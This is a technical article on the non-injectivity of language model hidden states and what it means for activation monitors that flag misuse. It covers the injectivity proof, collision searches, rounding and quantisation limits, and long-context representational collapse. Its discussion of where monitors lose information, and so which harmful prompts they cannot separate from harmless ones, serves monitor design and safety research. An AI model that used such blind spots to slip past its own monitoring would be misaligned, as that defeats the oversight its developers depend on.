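# Non-injectivity of language model representations and its consequences for monitoring

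## Hidden states, monitors and three ways information can be lost

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. AI developers have begun to monitor these for safety, using a small classifier that runs alongside the model. It flags hidden states that resemble those produced by dangerous requests or deceptive answers in the classifier's training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind classifiers of this kind, which Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

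If two different situations produce exactly the same numbers, any such classifier must give both the same score, however it is trained. Mathematicians call a map that sends two different inputs to the same output non-injective, or many-to-one. Whether language models are non-injective, at which step, and how much that matters for catching misuse are separate questions.

### From a prompt to hidden states

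Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right. Given the prompt "pick her lock", a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it produces one token per word here. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix, so it starts with three vectors. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

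A stack of layers changes these vectors step by step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions. The attention block comes first. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their vectors (after multiplying them by learned matrices), and adds the result to the position's own vector. No other step moves information between positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position alone: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. If x is the vector at one position, a layer computes

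x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Before each block, modern models also normalise the vector. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result by learned factors.

Because both blocks add their output to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Information in it persists unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another learned matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws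 its next token from them.

Stacking the three vectors after a given layer as rows gives the full hidden matrix. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) stress in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that each row depends only on the tokens up to its own position, which matters a good deal for monitoring. The bottom row is the last-token state. It is the only row that the whole prompt can influence, and the model computes the next token from it (von Strauss, 2025, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*).

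The prompts "pick her lock" and "pick my lock" have identical hidden states at the first position in every layer, because they begin with the same token. At the second position, their hidden states differ from the embedding layer onward. At the third, both start as the embedding of "lock" and can differ only after attention has copied information from the second position. So a claim that two prompts "look the same inside the model" needs to specify a layer and a position.

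### Injective and many-to-one maps

In a simplified example, the hidden state has two numbers and there are only four possible prompts, one of which we assume is harmful. Map A below records the prompt's verb in the first number and the owner of the lock in the second. Map B records only the verb.

| Prompt | Map A | Map B | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fix my lock | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| fix her lock | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | no |
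| pick my lock | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | no |
| pick her lock | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | yes |

Map A is injective because it sends the four prompts to four different vectors. Map B is many-to-one and has two collisions, which are pairs of different prompts that produce the same hidden state.

Many parts of a transformer are many-to-one over the full set of vectors they could receive. LayerNorm, for example, maps (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (11, 12, 13) all to roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the learned rescaling. But a component that merges some vectors need not merge any prompts, just as squaring gives 9 for both 3 and −3 but never gives the same result for two different positive numbers. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, and normalisation merges two of them only if they lead to vectors that it maps to the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models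 are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all parameter settings of a standard transformer, with exact arithmetic, no two prompts share a last-token state.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) distinguishes three senses of "invertible". In the strict sense, a map must be one-to-one and reach every possible output, which is true of no ordinary transformer. A weaker sense requires only that each input in some finite collection gets its own output, which is true of practically every model in use. Badger adopts a third sense, which is much harder to satisfy because it requires that the inverse can be found with a feasible amount of computation. None of these senses concerns the token the model finally emits, and next-token prediction is many-to-one because many prompts share a continuation.

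### Probes and activation monitors

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds the products to a constant. On Map A, weights of 1 and 1 with a constant of −1.5 give the four prompts scores of −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so only "pick her lock" scores above zero. No weights can do this on Map B, because both "pick" prompts have the same hidden state, (1, 0).

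An activation monitor runs a probe, or a more elaborate reader, alongside a model. Formally, it is one more map, from hidden states to a score, followed by a threshold. The linear version in Kramár and colleagues averages the probe's output over all tokens of the prompt, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if it exceeds the threshold. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, contrast such monitors with text monitors, in which a second language model reads the conversation. Text monitors can be precise, but running a second model on every step takes time and money, while an activation monitor reuses activations the first model has already computed.

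The company Reflection AI's own monitor is much more complex than a single weighted sum. It takes hidden states from selected layers, projects them into a smaller space, and feeds them to a recurrent network that updates a running summary of the conversation at each token. A final linear step then turns the summary into a harm score after every token. The monitor has about 350,000 trainable parameters. Each of these stages, too, may map different inputs to the same output.

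### Entropy, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Counting collisions shows whether a map merges inputs, and entropy can be used to measure how much information the merging loses. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value in bits. If the four prompts are equally likely, their entropy is 2 bits, the most that four alternatives allow. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the rule that applying a function never raises entropy, and preserves it only when the function is one-to-one on the values that actually occur. Map A keeps the full 2 bits, while Map B keeps 1 bit because it has two equally likely outputs.

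A monitor, however, needs only the label, not the whole prompt. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. One prompt in four is harmful, so the label has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Map A determines the label for every prompt, so it carries all 0.81 bits. Map B determines the label for the "fix" prompts but leaves both labels equally likely for the "pick" prompts. The remaining uncertainty averages half a bit, so Map B carries about 0.31 bits. If the label were "mentions picking" instead, Map B would lose no information about it, so how much a merger harms a monitor depends on the label.

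By the data-processing inequality, no later step can restore a distinction that an earlier one removed: I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), with equality whenever f is one-to-one (MIT OpenCourseWare notes). After Map B, any further layer and any monitor, however large, receives (1, 0) for both "pick" prompts. The monitor can flag both and accept a false alarm, or pass both and miss the harmful one. Adding randomness to the decision does not help it distinguish them.

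Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the data processing inequality to neural networks. Each layer takes its input only from the layer before, so information about a label cannot increase with depth. In a transformer, this holds for the full hidden matrix but not necessarily for a single row. At the embedding stage, the last-token state of "pick her lock" contains no information about whose lock it is. A few layers later, it may contain all of that information. This is consistent with the inequality because the row for "her" held the information from the start.

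### Exact, numerical and reader's losses

When somebody reports that a model "loses" information, the word may refer to any of three things.

An exact loss, or collision, occurs when two inputs produce exactly the same vector. No computation that uses only that vector can distinguish between the two inputs.

In a numerical loss, the vectors differ by less than the error in computing or storing them. Suppose two prompts give (1, 0.0001) and (1, 0.0004), and the hardware keeps three decimals. Both are stored as (1, 0.000), so the loss is exact for anything that reads the stored values. Whether prompts can be told apart depends on the size of the error relative to the margin, the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a set. If the error on each vector stays below half the margin, the nearest hidden state always belongs to the right prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues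 give a condition of this form for their prompt-recovery algorithm, applied one token at a time.

In a reader's loss, the vectors remain distinct and well separated, but whatever reads them fails to extract the information. Suppose an operator wants to flag "fix her lock" and "pick my lock" and pass the other two. Map A keeps the information needed, since the rule "flag if the two numbers differ" is always correct. But a linear probe with weights v and w and constant b cannot separate the two groups. It would need b < 0 to pass (0, 0), and both v + b > 0 and w + b > 0 to flag (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the last two gives v + w + 2b > 0, hence v + w + b > −b > 0, so the probe also flags (1, 1), which it should pass.

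*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Decryption creates usable information, which is information that a given class of readers can extract, and the paper concludes that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two positions are compatible because processing can increase what a limited reader is able to extract, even though it cannot increase mutual information.

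Confusing these losses leads to disagreements that are mostly about wording. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states lossless based on the absence of exact collisions, while Badger finds that language model embeddings contain relatively little information about their input. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct the prompt from a single last-token state, limited training to about 24 hours on one H100 GPU, and scored the reconstructions. Both findings can be true, because a state can be unique to its prompt even if no decoder trained so far can recover the prompt from it.

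### From the situation to the verdict

Between the facts a monitor is meant to track and the alarm it raises lie several maps in a row:

situation → text → tokens → hidden states → reader → verdict

The situation includes facts that are not in the prompt, such as whether the lock's owner has agreed. In the table above, we assumed that the wording alone determines whether a request is harmful. But a locksmith and a burglar can both write "pick her lock", and every later step is then the same for both. Tokenisation is usually reversible, though a tokeniser that lowercased its input would merge "US" with "us". The verdict has only two values, so a monitor has to be many-to-one. It should merge harmless prompts with one another, but not with harmful ones.

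When a monitor misses a distinction, its designer needs to know where the information was lost, because each kind of loss needs a different fix. If the text never contained the distinction, the monitor needs outside evidence, such as earlier conversations from the same account, and a larger probe will only learn to guess from tone. If the distinction is at another position or in another layer, the monitor should read from there. If rounding erased it, the monitor needs higher numerical precision. If the probe itself loses it, the monitor needs a different probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where taking the highest-scoring tokens worked better than averaging over all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. Their theorem supports this for facts that the prompt determines,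 rounding aside, but it doesn't apply to whether the user is a locksmith or a burglar when both would send the same prompt.

Researchers can also test where a monitor gets its information. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors had access to the original run. Others had only a rerun of the same model on an altered transcript, with the input paraphrased, the chat formatting changed or a system prompt added. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Monitors with access to the original run scored at most 0.014 higher than those using the best of the reruns. Paraphrasing lowered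 scores more: across four models, the monitors scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on paraphrased input and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the original. For these behaviours, most of the information the monitors used could be recovered from the transcript if the wording was intact, so a developer who had kept only the logs could rerun the model with little loss in monitor performance.

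## Why different prompts almost never share an exact hidden state

Different prompts almost never share an exact hidden state, which is surprising because some of a transformer's components can give the same output for different inputs. In the earlier LayerNorm example, (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give exactly the same output, and (2, 4, 6) gives almost the same one. The small difference arises because LayerNorm adds a constant ε, often 0.00001, to the variance to prevent division by zero. With that value of ε, the last entry of the output is 1.224743 for (2, 4, 6) and 1.224736 for the other two.

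Activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside the MLP, can also give the same output for different inputs. ReLU, common in older models, replaces every negative number with zero. SiLU, which Llama and Mistral models use, computes x/(1 + e^(−x)). Its curve dips below zero and rises again, so −1 and −1.6 both give about −0.269. Attention takes weighted sums, and many sets of vectors have the same weighted sum. With equal weights, for example, 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. Nikolaou and colleagues add that a block's output can cancel the vector it is added to, and that in networks made only of attention layers, the rows of the hidden matrix quickly become near-copies of one another.

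But a model can map different vectors to the same vector without doing so for any two prompts, because there are only finitely many prompts. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 of them at a time. The number of possible prompts has more than 4,800 digits, yet they are still isolated points in a continuous space. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a model with random parameters has, with probability one, no collisions (different prompts with the same hidden state), and that training does not create any. Their injectivity theorem was posted in October 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

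### A collision as an equation in the parameters

The proof holds two prompts fixed and varies the model. Let θ be the list of all the model's parameters, and r(s; θ) the last-token state that prompt s produces after the last layer, before the final normalisation. For two different prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

the squared distance between their last-token states. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0.

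A toy model shows which parameter values make two prompts share a hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and the last-token state of a two-word prompt is the embedding of the second word plus w times the embedding of the first. Then the states for "her lock" and "my lock" differ by w(E_her − E_my), where E_her and E_my are the embeddings of "her" and "my". The states are equal only if w = 0, in which case the first word has no effect on the last-token state, or if E_her = E_my. Each condition describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of values for w, E_her and E_my. A plane has no volume in this space (it has "measure zero"), so a point drawn at random from the space has probability zero of landing on either plane.

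A real transformer has billions of parameters and a far more complicated h, but its collisions follow the same pattern because h is real-analytic. This means that near every point, h equals a convergent power series, which is a polynomial with possibly infinitely many terms. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout any region with volume, however small, it is zero everywhere. So any two prompts either collide for every parameter setting or collide only on a set of settings with measure zero.

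Nikolaou and colleagues establish analyticity one component at a time. Matrix products and additions are polynomials. Softmax divides exponentials by a sum that is always positive. The square root in LayerNorm is analytic because ε keeps the number under it above zero. The activation functions SiLU and GELU are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions.

ReLU is not analytic, since it is zero for all negative inputs and positive for all positive ones. If the toy model used ReLU(w) in place of w, its two prompts would collide for every negative w, which is half of all parameter settings.

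### One setting that separates each pair

We still need to rule out the possibility that some pair of prompts collides for every θ. It is enough to find, for each pair, one setting of θ that gives the two prompts different hidden states. This setting need not resemble a trained model.

The construction is easy if the prompts end in different tokens. With weights that make every layer add nothing, the last-token state is the embedding of the last token, so giving the two tokens different embeddings makes the states differ. The same method works for prompts of different lengths, using the position vectors that GPT-2 learns for each position and adds to the token embeddings to account for word order.

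The harder case is a pair such as "pick her lock" and "pick my lock", which have the same length and the same last token. Here the proof uses one attention head, a part of the attention block with its own set of weights, and switches everything else off. The head is set so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ, here the second. It copies a fixed vector from that position if the token is "her" and nothing if the token is "my". The attention left for other positions could in principle cancel this difference, but the bound in the proof, with ε taken as negligible, implies that it cannot once the second position receives about three quarters of the attention. The two last-token states then differ, so h is not zero everywhere, and the collision set for this pair has measure zero.

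For each pair of different prompts, the parameters that give both prompts the same hidden state form a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and a random draw of the parameters avoids every collision with probability one. The margin, which is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two different prompts, is then the minimum of finitely many positive distances, so it is greater than zero.

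### Why training does not create collisions

Models are trained before they are used, and training might conceivably move the parameters onto the collision set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This step could create collisions only if it mapped a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume.

A single parameter θ with loss θ²/2 shows how that might happen. The gradient is θ, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η takes θ to (1 − η)θ. If η = 1, every starting point lands on zero. If η is between 0 and 1, the step moves nonzero points closer to zero, but different points remain different.

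The theorem assumes step sizes between 0 and 1. For a full transformer, whether a training step can shrink a region with positive volume to zero volume depends on the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The determinant is an analytic function of the parameters θ, and Nikolaou and colleagues give a parameter setting where it is nonzero. It is therefore nonzero almost everywhere, so the step cannot shrink such a region to zero volume. The same holds for any finite number of steps and any choice of training examples at each step.

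The result holds only for finitely many training steps, but even these can make a difference negligibly small. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.1, a thousand steps multiply θ by about 10⁻⁴⁶. If θ were the difference between two token embeddings, the tokens would still be distinct in the sense of the theorem, but no computer could tell them apart in practice. So training cannot make two prompts' hidden states exactly equal, but the proof sets no lower limit on the distance between them.

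There is some evidence that training does not push the hidden states of different prompts together. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured, at successive checkpoints, the distance from each prompt's last-token state to its nearest neighbour. For the one percent of prompts with the closest neighbours, this distance stayed at roughly a fifth of the average vector length throughout training.

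### Where the guarantee stops

Nikolaou and colleagues describe two ways to set a model's weights by hand so that different prompts share an exact hidden state. If two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other leaves the hidden state unchanged. If two position vectors are identical and the other weights suppress all other positional information, prompts that differ only at those positions can share a hidden state. Random initialisation produces such equalities with probability zero.

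Other gaps come from ordinary practice, and several of them affect models now in use:

- **Activation functions.** Nikolaou and colleagues list 18 models and model families, all with analytic activation functions. But seven of these, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token only to the few MLPs that score highest for it. A tiny change in the parameters can switch a token from one MLP to another, so the model as a whole is not analytic even though its activation function is.
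- **Initialisation.** The theorem assumes that the starting values of all parameters come from a distribution with a density, so that no exact value has positive probability. In practice, developers usually start the scaling factors in LayerNorm at exactly one and any bias terms at exactly zero. The argument for the untrained model is easy to adapt, because separating settings with those values exist. The argument for training would need more work.
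- **Optimiser.** Von Strauss extends the training result from plain gradient descent to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but excludes clipped gradients and low-precision updates, both of which are common in training large models.
- **Arithmetic.** The proof uses real numbers. A computer stores each entry of a hidden state in a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many possible states, and if prompts can be long enough there are more prompts than states.

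If an assumption fails, this proof cannot rule out collisions, but that does not show that they occur. Von Strauss expects that a related branch of mathematics could cover ReLU, for instance, but does not work this out.

However, in models that use rotary position encoding, the prompts "lock" and "lock lock", with nothing before them, have identical last-token states at every layer, whatever the parameters. The proof uses learned position vectors to separate prompts of different lengths. GPT-2 has these, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes, so repeated copies of a word start out with different hidden states. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models instead use rotary encoding, in which position affects only the attention weights. All positions in the two prompts therefore start with the same vector, and attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors. The weights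 sum to one, so the result is the same whatever the weights are. Every position then leaves the first layer with the same hidden state, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

Experiments on trained models fit this derivation. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the differences between hidden states at different positions in natural text disappeared when tokens were repeated, both with rotary encoding and with ALiBi, another scheme that acts only on attention weights. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the output of Llama-2's first attention layer for a single word with its output for the same word repeated 500 times after a short prefix, and concludes that the layer does not distinguish them.

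Adding a fixed start token is generally enough to give "lock" and "lock lock" different hidden states. The last "lock" then divides its attention between the start token and one copy of the word in the first prompt, but two copies in the second, so the weighted sums generally differ. Many models add such a token to every prompt, and chat formats open every conversation with the same marker. Confusing "lock" with "lock lock" hardly matters for catching misuse, but this exception means that for many current models the theorem holds only with a condition on how prompts begin.

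The theorem also concerns sequences of tokens, not texts. A tokeniser might encode "lock" as one token, while its vocabulary also contains "lo" and "ck", which together spell the same word. The two encodings count as different prompts in the proof, so they almost surely have different last-token states. A tokeniser normally produces only one encoding of a text, but a model generating text token by token can produce another. An activation monitor then receives different vectors for identical words and has to learn to treat them alike.

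### The same result at every layer

Monitors often read hidden states from the middle of a model, but the main theorem concerns the last layer. Von Strauss considers the collision sets of all pairs of prompts together, one layer at a time. For each layer, the map from prompts to last-token states is either non-injective for every parameter setting or injective for all settings outside a set of measure zero.

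In the second case, the set of injective settings is also open and dense, meaning that a small enough change to an injective model leaves it injective, and an arbitrarily small change can make any non-injective model injective. If each layer is injective for at least one setting, almost all settings make every layer injective at once.

Both cases occur. At the embedding stage, "pick her lock" and "pick my lock" have the same last-token state for all parameter settings. After the first layer, the single-head construction separates them. A rotary model without a start token stays in the first case at every layer, because "lock" and "lock lock" always collide. Finding one parameter setting that separates all prompts is enough to show that a layer is in the second case, but the dichotomy does not supply that setting.

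### Searching for collisions in trained models

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from English Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a set of Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs for each model. They counted a pair as a collision if its two states were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none in any model or layer.

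Many of these pairs end in different tokens, which makes them easy to tell apart. A smaller test better shows whether earlier words affect the last-token state. The researchers took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to each. All the prompts end in the same words and have the same next token, "dog", so their last-token states can differ only because of what came before the sentence.

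The table gives the smallest distance between any two last-token states in each test.

| Model | Mixed texts: first layer | Middle | Last | Same ending: first layer | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 | 0.012 | 0.265 | 3.494 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 | 0.087 | 2.302 | 18.913 |
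| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 | – | – | – |

The figures for mixed texts come from the paper's layer-by-layer comparison. The paper also compares the same models with compressed versions, and there it gives different minimum last-layer distances for the uncompressed models: 1.274 for Llama, 1.136 for Mistral and 8.780 for Phi. Its discussion of the closest pairs also gives 1.274 for Llama, but 1.146 for Mistral. All of these distances are far above the threshold, so the finding of no collisions stands, but the margins may not be accurate to three decimal places.

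The largest search started from the ten prompts whose last-token states were closest together. The researchers appended every vocabulary token to each prompt and compared the results, for GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 3 1B. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. That total fits Gemma, whose vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs per starting prompt, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives only about 13 billion pairs in total by the same count. More importantly, the Gemma total suggests that the two prompts in each pair share a starting prompt. If so, they differ only in their last token, which is the easiest difference for a model to preserve because that token's embedding goes straight into the last-token state. The 50 million pairs with the same ending are therefore better evidence on whether a model retains information about earlier words.

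Von Strauss ran a similar search on Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts cut from 100,000 film reviews and web texts. The models ran in 16-bit arithmetic, and only states that matched in every bit counted as collisions. Von Strauss found no collisions, although some did appear when the stored states were rounded to 4 bits per entry.

All these searches use ordinary text and cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so none would have found the pair "lock" and "lock lock". They are good evidence that the prompts people write do not collide, but weak evidence about prompts designed to collide.

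### How much the theorem is worth

An obvious objection is that the result is nearly automatic. If we assign a random real number to every possible prompt, then with probability one no two prompts share a number. This assignment is injective, but we can't learn anything about what a prompt means from its number. Badger attributes the lack of collisions in practical models partly to the large number of entries in their hidden states.

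The theorem applies to hidden states with as few as four entries, so it covers a transformer with GPT-2's vocabulary and context length that represents every prompt with four numbers. If those numbers lay between −1 and 1, at least two prompts would have hidden states less than 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ apart, but the model would still count as lossless.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues concerns the parameters that random initialisation and training reach. They do not claim that transformers can represent only injective functions. Earlier theorems had shown that parameters exist with which transformers approximate a very wide range of functions, including ones that merge many inputs. The new theorem is a fair answer to the common belief that LayerNorm or attention must erase part of the prompt. It does not answer the objection about random numbers, which is that the states may be distinct without being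 usefully so.

Nikolaou and colleagues appended the same 1,000 tokens, one at a time, to each of 100 prompts and recorded the smallest distance between the resulting states in GPT-2 Small. Averaged over the prompts, this distance rose from 1.85 after the first layer to 4.64 after the twelfth. Over the same layers, the intrinsic dimension of the states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, fell from about 21 to 16. The researchers conclude that the model organises prompts into fewer directions without pushing them together. They also point to SipIt, their algorithm for recovering prompts from hidden states, though it reads the full hidden matrix and not just the last-token state.

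These distances are far from tiny, at least for prompts that differ in their last token. Von Strauss found that in Llama and Qwen models, hidden states get longer from layer to layer, and the margins stay roughly constant once divided by the average length. If GPT-2 behaves the same way, much of the rise with depth from 1.85 to 4.64 comes from longer hidden states.

A hidden state can be hard to decode even when it is well separated from the states of other prompts. On 512-token inputs, the decoder that Badger trained for a small transformer got about 5.0% of the tokens right. The figure was 4.7% for an untrained transformer, so training the model to predict text made its last-token state barely more readable.

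The distance between hidden states can also shrink without limit. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral were code snippets that differed only in newlines at the end. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that for this kind of pair, where one prompt is the same as the other except that its final token appears once more, the last-token states get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. With exact arithmetic the states may never become equal, but according to *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), rounding makes them identical in a long enough run of one token.

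## How limited precision and long contexts bring prompts together

The injectivity theorem assumes that hidden states consist of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Most language models run in one of two 16-bit formats, bf16 or fp16. Besides a sign bit, bf16 has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and 7 for its digits, while fp16 has 5 and 10. Between 1 and 2, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, and between 64 and 128 only multiples of one half. Rounding to these values can merge states that exact arithmetic keeps apart. Long prompts add to the risk, because some changes to a long prompt barely move its last-token state.

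### More token sequences than states

At 16 bits per entry, the 4,096 entries of a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B take up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 different states. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token can carry up to log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. A sequence of 3,862 tokens can carry about 65,533 bits, and a sequence of 3,863 tokens can carry about 65,550, which is more than a state can hold. At 3,863 tokens or more, there are more token sequences than last-token states, so some sequences must share a state whatever the model's parameters. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times longer than this threshold.

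Nearly all of these sequences, however, are random strings of tokens. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so each token carries fewer bits. If we assume 3 bits per token, plausible texts outnumber the states only when the texts are longer than about 21,800 tokens. Even then, the argument concerns all the texts people could write, rather than the ones they do write. A trillion prompts form about 2^79 pairs. If their states were spread at random over just 2^200 values, the chance of any collision would be below 2^−120. Real states are not spread at random, since similar prompts tend to have similar states. Whether real prompts collide therefore depends on how far apart the states of similar prompts are, not on the total number of states.

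The full hidden matrix avoids the problem because it grows with the prompt. Each new token adds at most 17 bits of information to the prompt and a row of 65,536 bits to the matrix, so a shortage of possible matrices never forces two prompts to share one.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) proves a similar limit on what a model can write. Suppose a prompt has m vectors of d entries each, every entry lies between −r and r, and the model cannot distinguish values within the same interval of width ε. The model can then produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. As with the full hidden matrix, the exponent grows with the length of the prompt. With 2^16 distinguishable values per entry and Llama's dimensions, this gives the same figure of about 3,862 tokens of freely chosen output per prompt vector. The proof assumes evenly spaced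 values, but floating-point numbers are denser near zero.

### How much error the margin can absorb

Suppose that rounding moves every hidden state by at most r. Two states a distance D apart stay at least D − 2r apart, since each can move at most r towards the other. If m is the margin, all the prompts therefore keep different states when r is less than m/2. This limit can't be raised, because moves of m/2 can bring the two closest states together at their midpoint. Von Strauss calls m/2 the robust injectivity radius.

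The result gives a bound for quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits. The simplest quantiser replaces each entry with the nearest multiple of a step δ, so an entry moves by at most δ/2. A vector with d entries then moves by at most √d · δ/2, which is less than m/2 whenever

δ < m/√d.

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so a step smaller than one sixty-fourth of the margin cannot create collisions.

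A larger rounding step does not necessarily make two states identical, because all 4,096 pairs of entries must round to the same values. A single pair that differs by more than one step prevents this. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the distance between two states is spread evenly over all their entries.

### Rounding activations and rounding weights

Von Strauss tested the effect of limited precision by rounding the last-token states saved from each layer in the collision search on Llama and Qwen models. The rounding step was 2R/(2^b − 1), where b is the number of bits and R is the largest absolute value in that layer's saved states. At 8 bits, no prompts collided in any model. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

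For this model, the bound guarantees no collisions at 8 bits if R is below about twice the margin, and at 4 bits if R is below about an eighth of it. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition is consistent with finding no collisions in any layer, and that the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appear. This check is only approximate because the plotted margins are the first percentile of nearest-neighbour distances, and the true minimum can be much smaller.

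The quantiser is also crude, because one unusually large entry sets the step for the whole layer. If R is 100, the 4-bit step is about 13.3, and every entry between −6.6 and 6.6 becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that clipping extreme values or scaling each entry separately could reduce the distortion, but tested neither. Other 4-bit formats might therefore produce far fewer collisions.

The runs that von Strauss calls "full precision" used bf16, so they do not test the theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic. They produced no collisions, and the use of bf16 makes this result more useful for monitoring because many deployed models run in bf16. Pairs of states within 0.01 of each other were common only in the early layers of these runs. After 4-bit rounding, such pairs appeared at every depth and became much more frequent in the last third of the network.

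Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with quantised weights. Quantising the weights produces a slightly different model, but that model can still compute its hidden states in 16 bits. The theorem gives no guarantee for such models, because weights restricted to a grid form a set of measure zero. Still, a collision would require a coincidence, such as two tokens' embeddings rounding to the same vector. Quantising activations applies a many-to-one map directly to the hidden state, so compressing saved activations for later review risks merging prompts in a way that compressing only the weights does not.

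### Representational collapse in long prompts

Von Strauss also compared prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. The margins stayed roughly the same relative to the average length of the state vectors. A second measure, the distance between two states divided by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, tended to fall as prompts got longer. Von Strauss takes this as a sign that longer contexts bring the hardest pairs closer together. But the pairs were random, and unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the measure would fall with length even if the states stayed equally far apart. Testing whether a single token matters less in a long prompt requires pairs of prompts that are nearly the same.

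In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of prompts that differ only by one extra copy of the final token. They called the convergence of the two prompts' representations "representational collapse". Suppose a prompt consists of a start token with the value 0 followed by copies of the digit "1", each with the value 1, and that attention weights all positions equally. The weighted sum at the last position is 18/19 ≈ 0.947 for 18 copies and 19/20 = 0.95 for 19. Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/256, so both round to 243/256. The exact difference is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of copies.

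The general proof follows the same pattern. Attention scores are bounded, so the weight on any one token tends to zero as the prompt grows, and one extra copy changes the weighted sum less and less. Both prompts end in the same token, so attention adds its output to the same starting vector in each. The MLP and the later layers are continuous, so a small enough difference in their inputs produces only a small difference in their outputs.

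The proof also assumes that positional information fades with distance, which Barbero and colleagues acknowledge is not always true of rotary encoding. But in their simulations of a single untrained layer, the states converged under all four ways of handling position they tried, including rotary encoding and no positional encoding.

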